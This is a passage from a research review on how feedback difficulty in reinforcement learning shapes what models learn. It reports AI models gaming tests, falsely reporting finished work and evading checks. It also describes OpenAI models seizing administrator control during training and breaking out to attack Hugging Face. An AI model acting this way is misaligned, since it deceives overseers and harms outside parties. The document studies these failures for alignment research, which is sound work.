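| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |

Cheating was easy to reproduce, but broad misalignment was not. In the first row, one test accounts for about five-sixths of the average, and the model gave few misaligned answers to general questions. In two of the four models, the documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, contrary to Anthropic's finding. Part of the effect in those models may therefore come from the documents about cheating rather than from rewards for it.

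These open models may be less prone to emergent misalignment. When Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 32B on the original insecure code, its average rose by only about four points. Inoculation prompts didn't clearly help. With Olmo 7B, the worst results for framing a colleague and disrupting monitoring came from runs that used them.

Yudelson and Ivanov found even less spread. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a more varied set of coding tasks that rewarded cheating, and let the models discover the tricks. Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before doing so. Both models also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks. But their scores on Anthropic's six evaluations stayed near zero, apart from one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to make the misalignment worse by adding a prompt that called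 cheating evil, but this had almost no effect.

Both models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them by imitation, so they were capable of it. Yudelson and Ivanov think reinforcement learning taught the models a set of tricks rather than a general character. The models often tried one trick on a new task and gave up if it failed, whereas a model that aimed to maximise its reward would keep trying. Other explanations are that the training was too short, or that Anthropic's documents and prompts had led its model to associate cheating with malice.

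Published studies may exaggerate how often cheating spreads. One commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post knew of several earlier failed, unpublished attempts to produce emergent misalignment by rewarding cheating. Another asked whether prompts closer to the training tasks would have revealed hidden misalignment, as they did in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that cheating spreads between coding problems much more readily in GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models, at least when the models learn to cheat by imitation.

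### Working for the grader

These evaluations mostly look for malice, but cheating could also teach a model to do whatever it expects a grader to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to measure this. They take two copies of a model and train each on invented documents about its graders and its developer. In the first copy's documents, graders reward one style of code and the developer prefers another. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The *grader gap* is

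how often the first copy uses the first style − how often the second copy uses it

If the first copy uses it in 93% of programs and the second in 7%, the gap is 86 percentage points, which means the model mostly favours the grader's side. A gap near zero means it favours neither side.

Højmark and colleagues measured the gap in two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. The gap averaged 86 points in the cheating version of GPT-OSS 120B and 33 in the original. It changed much less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had picked up cheating less strongly. So a model can pass tests for malice and still have learned to pursue something its developers didn't intend.

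The gap also grew during a reinforcement learning run on OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Late in the run, whether the model kept a promise to a supervisor depended far more than it had earlier on whether the model had learned that graders reward honesty. This is some of the clearest evidence of goal drift during training, but reward errors may not have caused it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied part of o3's training. They found that the model reasoned more and more about how its work would be graded, but it very rarely succeeded in cheating, and they found no sign of a malicious persona.

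Accurate grading can't rule out that a model learns to work for the grader instead of the developer. If the grader always rewards what the developer wants, both goals earn the same reward, just as going to the corner and going to the cheese do when the cheese is always in the corner. Grading errors add an incentive to work for the grader, because they create cases in which only a model that does so gets full marks.

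A model can do serious harm in pursuit of a high score, without malice. Rogero describes how OpenAI models exploited an internal software system for over two months during training. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later gained administrator control. OpenAI revoked that control after a crash in July 2026 and continued training. The models soon broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on their tests. There was no comparison run without the earlier exploits, so it is unclear how much rewarding them contributed to the attack.

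### Looking successful

Ryan Greenblatt describes a less dramatic problem in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large projects that were hard to check. The models skipped difficult parts of the work, played down problems and reported that they had finished. On some kinds of very hard task, Opus 4.6 cheated in well over half of attempts. Other copies of the model asked to review the work sometimes accepted its misleading reports.

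In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a new design. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. The model's report presented this as a deliberate choice to keep the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

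He calls the pattern *apparent-success-seeking* and suspects that reinforcement learning caused it. If graders can't check a task properly, a model can get a higher reward by leaving out the parts where a failure would be obvious and not mentioning the omission. He guesses that the models have a jumble of habits that earned high rewards in training and carried over to real work. He doesn't think they have a coherent plan to deceive people.

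Greenblatt observed finished models, though, not the training that produced them. Some failures may come from lack of skill, and he admits he often can't tell. A model may also repeat a false claim because another copy's report misled it. Some of the behaviour could come from correct rewards. Developers penalise models for tampering with tests, and a model that generalised too broadly from this might avoid changing tests that needed to change. Greenblatt is unsure how much of the problem would remain if every reward in training were correct.

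The behaviour also appears outside Rogero's projects. He cites a study by the research group Transluce that found high rates of exaggerated success and evasion of checks in real coding sessions, with severe cases in nearly 2% of sessions. In Epoch AI's pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra similarly presented failures caused by its own settings as a key finding.

Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on work like his, but he expected it to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about quality. That pattern would fit his explanation, since developers would find it hardest to correct the rewards on those tasks, but it would also fit a simple lack of skill. A better test would be to train two versions of a model, correct the grading of hard-to-check tasks for only one, and compare their honesty on other work.

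### Drift within one run

Some of the behaviour Greenblatt describes appears only after a model has worked for a long time. Opus 4.5 tended to stop early as it neared the limit on how much text it could process at once. Opus 4.6 had a limit of a million tokens and often began to cut corners at around 500,000 to 700,000. The model's parameters don't change during such a run, so this isn't drift caused by training in the usual sense. Giving the remaining work to a new copy with an empty context often helped, which suggests that the tendency is stronger later in a run.

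Training may still be the underlying cause. Greenblatt suggests that models may have lost reward for long attempts, or for attempts that ran out of space, and so learned to finish before that could happen. The habit would then be present from the start of each run but appear only near the end. Alternatively, a model may imitate what is already in its context, so one misleading progress report leads to more. Such a run could go wrong even if no reward in training had been faulty.

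Changes in a model's motivations during a run may sometimes persist after it ends. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that copies of a model could pass new motivations to one another through shared context. For example, if an agent saves notes for the next one, those notes could carry its motivations into the next run.

### Which difficulties have spread?

The evidence for spread comes almost entirely from exploitable false positives and from training on deliberately bad examples, but errors can also spread without cheating. According to Rogero, OpenAI trained a model to have a "nerdy" personality using a reward model that happened to give higher scores for mentioning goblins and similar creatures. The trained model mentioned them more often, OpenAI used its outputs to train other models, and several models ended up mentioning goblins excessively. The error spread through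 the reused training data and did not change how the models treated people.

Random grading errors affect a model differently from bad training examples. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became much less safe and less accurate when 10% of its training examples were wrong. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment once 25% of health examples or 75% of code examples were bad. These models learned by imitation, which reinforces every example, including the bad ones, whereas reinforcement learning with random grading errors still favours good answers as long as J is positive.

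Random noise of that kind should therefore cause little spread to other tasks. None of these studies tested that prediction, and Rogero's report doesn't describe a test either. Rad, Plesner and their colleagues trained models with random errors, but measured how well the models solved new coding problems, not whether they became less honest. Running Anthropic's evaluations on models like theirs could test the prediction with fairly few resources.

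None of these experiments isolates delay either. To do that, an experiment would need to give a model accurate rewards after different delays, then test its behaviour on other tasks. Greenblatt's account suggests that delay has an indirect effect, since developers who can't wait for real results may reward work that only looks finished. Expensive grading could have the same effect, but none of these experiments varied the cost of grading and then checked whether behaviour changed on other tasks.

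*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* comes closest to testing the effects of disagreement about values. It partly rewards a small model for flattering users in medical conversations. But the researchers added this flaw deliberately, and few informed people would defend it. A more informative experiment would train two copies of a model on a disputed question, with graders from opposite sides, and check whether the copies also differed in honesty or willingness to follow instructions.

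## Can tasks be placed in one order of feedback difficulty?

Some feedback difficulties slow learning, some change what the model learns, and a few seem to change how it behaves on other tasks. Wei's law and the RL Feasibility Index each imply a ranking of tasks by overall difficulty, which has to combine these different harms.

### What a single score assumes

The simplest score is a weighted sum:

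difficulty = w₁ × latency + w₂ × cost + w₃ × noise + w₄ × confounding + w₅ × disputed values

The weights determine how much of one difficulty offsets a given amount of another. If confounding has twice the weight of latency, removing one point of confounding always offsets adding two points of latency.

*FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can rediscover published scientific findings, gives each of its 30 tasks a single difficulty score. The score is the sum of three ratings from 1 to 3, one of which is for the risk that confounding will mislead the agent. A total of 5 or 6 is "medium". A task rated 3 for confounding and 1 on the other two ratings gets the same total as a task rated 1 for confounding and 2 on the others. A simple analysis will probably give the wrong answer in the first task, while the second involves more work but needs only a simple comparison.

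Adding the ratings is reasonable there because the total is meant to approximate how much work a task takes, and amounts of work add up. Adding them is less obviously reasonable for feedback, where extra work may not lead to the right policy.

How much one score should count relative to another can also depend on the task's other scores. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, the human effort needed for novel work that software can check is proportional to ν(1 − αv), where ν is the novel share of the work, v is how verifiable it is, and α is how well the AI system corrects itself. If α is 0.5, making the work fully verifiable saves 20% of the effort on a job when ν is 0.4, and 40% when ν is 0.8. A more elaborate formula could account for this, but any single ranking has to assume that the order depends only on the tasks, not on who is training which model for what purpose.

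### Budgets and starting habits

Suppose a model solves 50% of problems, and training with a perfect grader would raise that by one percentage point every ten updates. A noisy grader, which makes random errors, reduces the gain to 0.6 points. With a leaky grader, the model improves at the full rate until it solves 70% of problems, then learns a trick that earns full marks and stops improving.

| Updates | Noisy grader | Leaky grader |
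|---|---|---|
| 200 | 62% | 70% |
| 333 | 70% | 70% |
| 500 | 80% | 70% |

A developer who can run only 200 updates should prefer the leaky grader, and one who can run 500 should prefer the noisy one. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers built eight biases into model judges. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 updates and never exploited the other two, so all eight would have looked harmless in a run of 50 updates.

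The model's starting habits matter too. Egashira and colleagues' "python" loophole ruined two models and had no effect on a third, which never wrote the word. The same is true of graders that make no mistakes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that learning is slow if the grader gives similar scores to all the responses a policy is likely to produce. The time needed to gain a given amount of reward is at least a constant times

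variance^(−1/3)

where the variance is that of the rewards for the starting policy's responses.

Suppose an essay grader designed for advanced students is used to train a weak policy and a strong one, each of which writes two kinds of essay equally often. The weak policy's essays score 0.10 and 0.12, and the strong policy's score 0.5 and 0.9. The grader ranks both pairs correctly, but the variance of the scores is 0.0001 for the weak policy and 0.04 for the strong one. If nothing else differs, the theorem's minimum training time is about seven times as long for the weak policy. How well a grader works for training therefore depends on the model being trained. The theorem assumes exact gradients, but Razin and colleagues' experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support it.

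Difficulty also varies within a task. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), which studies how models respond when users push an answer, treats the effort of checking as a property of the claim instead of the task. In its logic puzzles, ruling out a claim such as "the Dane owns the dog" may take one clue or several combined.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) found that, in one training set of software repairs, 71.3% of the tasks that models never solved had tests that reject valid solutions, compared with 18.2% of the tasks that models sometimes solved. Some of the tasks that look hardest may therefore be of ordinary difficulty but have faulty tests. Among the never-solved tasks, these flaws were more common when there were four or more tests of the repair (83.3%) than when there was one (61.5%). Adding tests to catch bad programs may therefore increase the risk of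 rejecting valid ones.

### Five tasks compared

The ratings below are judgements, not measurements. They apply to the grader in brackets. "Confounding" includes a grader's own bias towards some trait. Two tasks have no clear order if each is harder than the other in at least one column.

| Task | Latency | Cost | Random noise | Confounding | Disputed values | No clear order with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
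| Competition mathematics (answer key) | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | – |
| Code with thin tests (the tests) | Low | Low | Low | High | Low | Forecasting |
| Forecasting a year ahead (the outcome) | High | Low | High | Medium | Low | Code, research agenda, moral advice |
| Judging a research agenda (expert panel) | Medium | High | High | High | Medium | Forecasting, moral advice |
| Moral advice (users' ratings) | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High | Forecasting, research agenda |

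Mathematics gets a "low" rating for confounding because, according to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong answer, although they reject 7–14% of right ones. Code gets "high" partly because, in another study, an automated attacker sampled tasks from a popular benchmark and found wrong repairs that passed the tests for 28.5% of them. Forecasting gets "medium" because many questions can share a cause. For example, in a year of rising markets, an always optimistic policy will earn high rewards on hundreds of questions.

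Six of the ten pairs of tasks have a clear order however the difficulties are weighted. The order of the other four depends on the weights. For example, if low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3 and all weights are equal, forecasting scores 10 and code scores 7. But code becomes harder than forecasting once confounding has more than four times the weight of each of the other difficulties.

A small change in judgement can also create or remove an order between tasks. Zhang found that leaky tests did no measurable harm to a small model, so code could defensibly be rated "medium". Forecasting would then be at least as hard as code in every column.

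The order changes again with the failure a developer wants to avoid. These orders are also judgements, and the last is the least certain.

| Failure | Order, from least to most affected |
|---|---|
| Slow learning | Mathematics and code; moral advice; research agenda; forecasting |
| Reward misspecification | Mathematics; forecasting; code; research agenda and moral advice |
| Misgeneralization | No order from feedback alone |
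| Goal drift | Mathematics and forecasting; research agenda and moral advice; code |

Forecasting is the slowest task to learn because each round of live questions takes a year, but its reward is less prone to misspecification because outcomes are hard to game. Moral advice is hard to rank on misspecification because it may have no single true reward to compare with users' ratings.

Misgeneralization depends mainly on the range of training situations, and mathematics could easily be the task where it is worst. Every competition problem has an answer, so a policy that always gives an answer earns the same reward as a policy that gives one only when the problem has a solution. The two policies would behave differently on a problem with no solution.

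Code ranks last for goal drift because most of the evidence for spread comes from models that earned rewards by cheating on coding tests. Similar experiments on the other tasks might change this order.

### Does a more accurate grader train a better model?

Grader accuracy is the easiest component of feedback difficulty to measure, but it often predicts training results poorly. This is evidence against ranking tasks by a single score, which should at least work for one component at a time.

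*xVerify* (2025) introduces a language model that compares answers with an answer key. On a test set of varied questions, the 7-billion-parameter version was right 97.5% of the time, compared with 65.9% for Math-Verify, a widely used rule-based checker. The researchers then trained two models with each grader and averaged their accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Trained with Math-Verify | Trained with xVerify |
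|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.6% | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 57.2% | 60.4% | 61.2% |

An advantage of nearly 32 points in grading accuracy added only 0.8 points in each case. This is partly because Math-Verify did badly on question types it wasn't designed for. On mathematics alone, it was right 86.7% of the time. The models also learned to put their answers in the box that Math-Verify looks for, which probably made it more accurate during training than on the test set. Egashira and colleagues similarly found that models learned to avoid a format that the grader rejected. Models trained with xVerify reached their final level in fewer updates, so grading accuracy may have affected training speed more than the end result. The researchers describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

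How much a grader's accuracy matters also depends on the questions. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), using a strong model as the grader was very important when the training answers were harder to verify. It mattered much less on competition problems, probably because many of them have numerical answers that a simple rule can check.

Reward models show a similar pattern. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) measured how often reward models picked the best of four responses, and used 17 of the models to train the same policy. Reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some with top scores produced much worse ones, mainly because they had been built from a different starting model than the policy. Testing the reward model alone would not reveal this mismatch.

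The same benchmark was a good predictor when there was no training. Malik and colleagues had a model write 16 answers to each question and let 113 reward models choose among them. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their choices. Choosing among fixed answers doesn't change what the model writes, whereas training can lead it to write answers that the grader judges less reliably.

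Accuracy still matters. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive relationship between accuracy and policy performance. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that accuracy on human preferences predicted people's opinion of the trained models better than the other measures tried. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient, which seems right.

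Some better measures detect weaknesses that a policy could exploit. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* suggests that a reward model's lowest score across subjects may predict training results better than its average, because the policy can exploit any weak subject. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that explain their verdicts. Accuracy predicted training results poorly, but a score that also checked the explanations had a 0.947 correlation with those results on one benchmark. A grader that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason may well fail when the policy's answers change.

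### Dividing hard tasks by kind

Some researchers sort hard tasks into kinds instead of ranking them. One division is between work that is hard to check now and work that may never be settled. A plan to open shops in a new country is hard to judge on the day someone writes it, but a year of sales will show whether its predictions were right. Similarly, an AI developer can ask users six weeks later how the AI's advice turned out. But even after two years, experts may still disagree about whether a theoretical research agenda was any good.

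This division helps developers choose a remedy. They can wait for forecasts to resolve, or train on old questions whose answers the model has never seen. Waiting doesn't help with a moral disagreement that more facts won't resolve. But a task can fall between the two kinds, because its outcome may be hard to interpret even once it's known. For example, if the new shops fail during a recession, the plan may still have been sound.

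*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) divides tasks by how well people can judge them. The paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is about using AI agents to research whether more advanced AI systems are safe. A *crisp* task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success. A *fuzzy* task doesn't, but people may still judge it reliably. For example, people can easily see whether a picture contains a bus, even though it is hard to specify what makes something a picture of one. In the worst category, *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, there are no clear criteria and human judgement is systematically flawed.

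Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that 19th-century physicists thought carried light. Physicists widely accepted it without good evidence, so if they had been grading an AI system's theories, they would have rewarded belief in the aether.

Physicists eventually corrected the mistake through experiments. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety researchers can't rely on this process, because a mistaken assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone notices. The harm from a flawed judgement therefore depends on how difficult the judgement is and whether there is a safe chance to correct it.

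They also describe a problem that scores for individual attempts would miss. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. If they all rest on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 20%. So someone could grade each paper accurately and still be far too confident in the ten papers taken together.

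Moral advice doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, since calling human judgement flawed implies that there is a correct answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* classes tasks with irreducible disagreement as *unverifiable*. It divides the rest into *fully verifiable* tasks, which someone can check directly, and *ideally verifiable* tasks, which someone can check only with the right supporting evidence.

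### When one ranking is good enough

A single ranking is still useful for rough forecasts of which work AI will automate. Someone comparing 900 occupations can't specify a budget and a starting model for each, and the main difficulties tend to occur together. Payroll work is easier to grade than psychotherapy under almost any weighting of these difficulties. Mathematics comes first in every column of the table of five tasks.

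Such a forecast also doesn't have to predict whether the resulting systems do what people want, because companies may automate a task either way, as Catalini and colleagues expect.

The ranking is most reliable for tasks with very different scores. The separate ratings are more informative than their total for comparing two tasks with similar scores or deciding how to train a particular model.

### An experiment that could settle the question

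Researchers could test for a single scale by varying all five difficulties on one task. Suppose a model plans trips for simulated travellers, and a program that knows every price and timetable calculates how good each plan really is. Each difficulty would have an easy and a hard setting:

- Latency: the verdict arrives immediately or many updates later.
- Cost: each grade uses a little or a lot of a fixed grading budget.
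- Random noise: the grader makes no random errors or reverses some of its verdicts.
- Confounding: the grader ignores museum visits or gives extra credit for them.
- Disputed values: all the raters want cheap trips, or half of them want comfort instead.

Running each of the 2⁵ = 32 combinations five times in each of two model families would take 320 runs, all with the same computing power, grading budget and number of days. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* uses a similar method on a small scale, pairing an easy-to-check question with a hard-to-check one about the same puzzle and clues.

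The researchers would first adjust the hard settings until each difficulty, on its own, lowered the true reward by five points after 500 updates. All five difficulties would then have the same score on a single scale. The researchers would mainly test whether the losses stay equal after 2,000 updates and in the other model family. If the loss from noise shrank to one point after 2,000 updates while the loss from confounding grew to 30, no single score could be right for both 500 and 2,000 updates.

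The combinations would test whether the harms add up. If noise and confounding each cause a five-point loss, a weighted sum predicts a ten-point loss when both are present. A loss of 25 points would mean that each makes the other worse, while a loss of six would mean that their effects largely overlap.

Besides the final score, the researchers would need to record how quickly each model learned and how well its plans suited each group of travellers. They could look for misgeneralization by testing the models in cities where a museum visit makes the trip worse, and for goal drift by comparing the models' honesty on unrelated tasks.

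A clear result for trip planning might not carry over to tasks such as judging research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying tasks that experts find easy to judge and non-experts find hard. Repeating the experiment on such a task, with non-experts grading and experts providing the true reward, would show whether the exchange rates change when the graders' mistakes are real.
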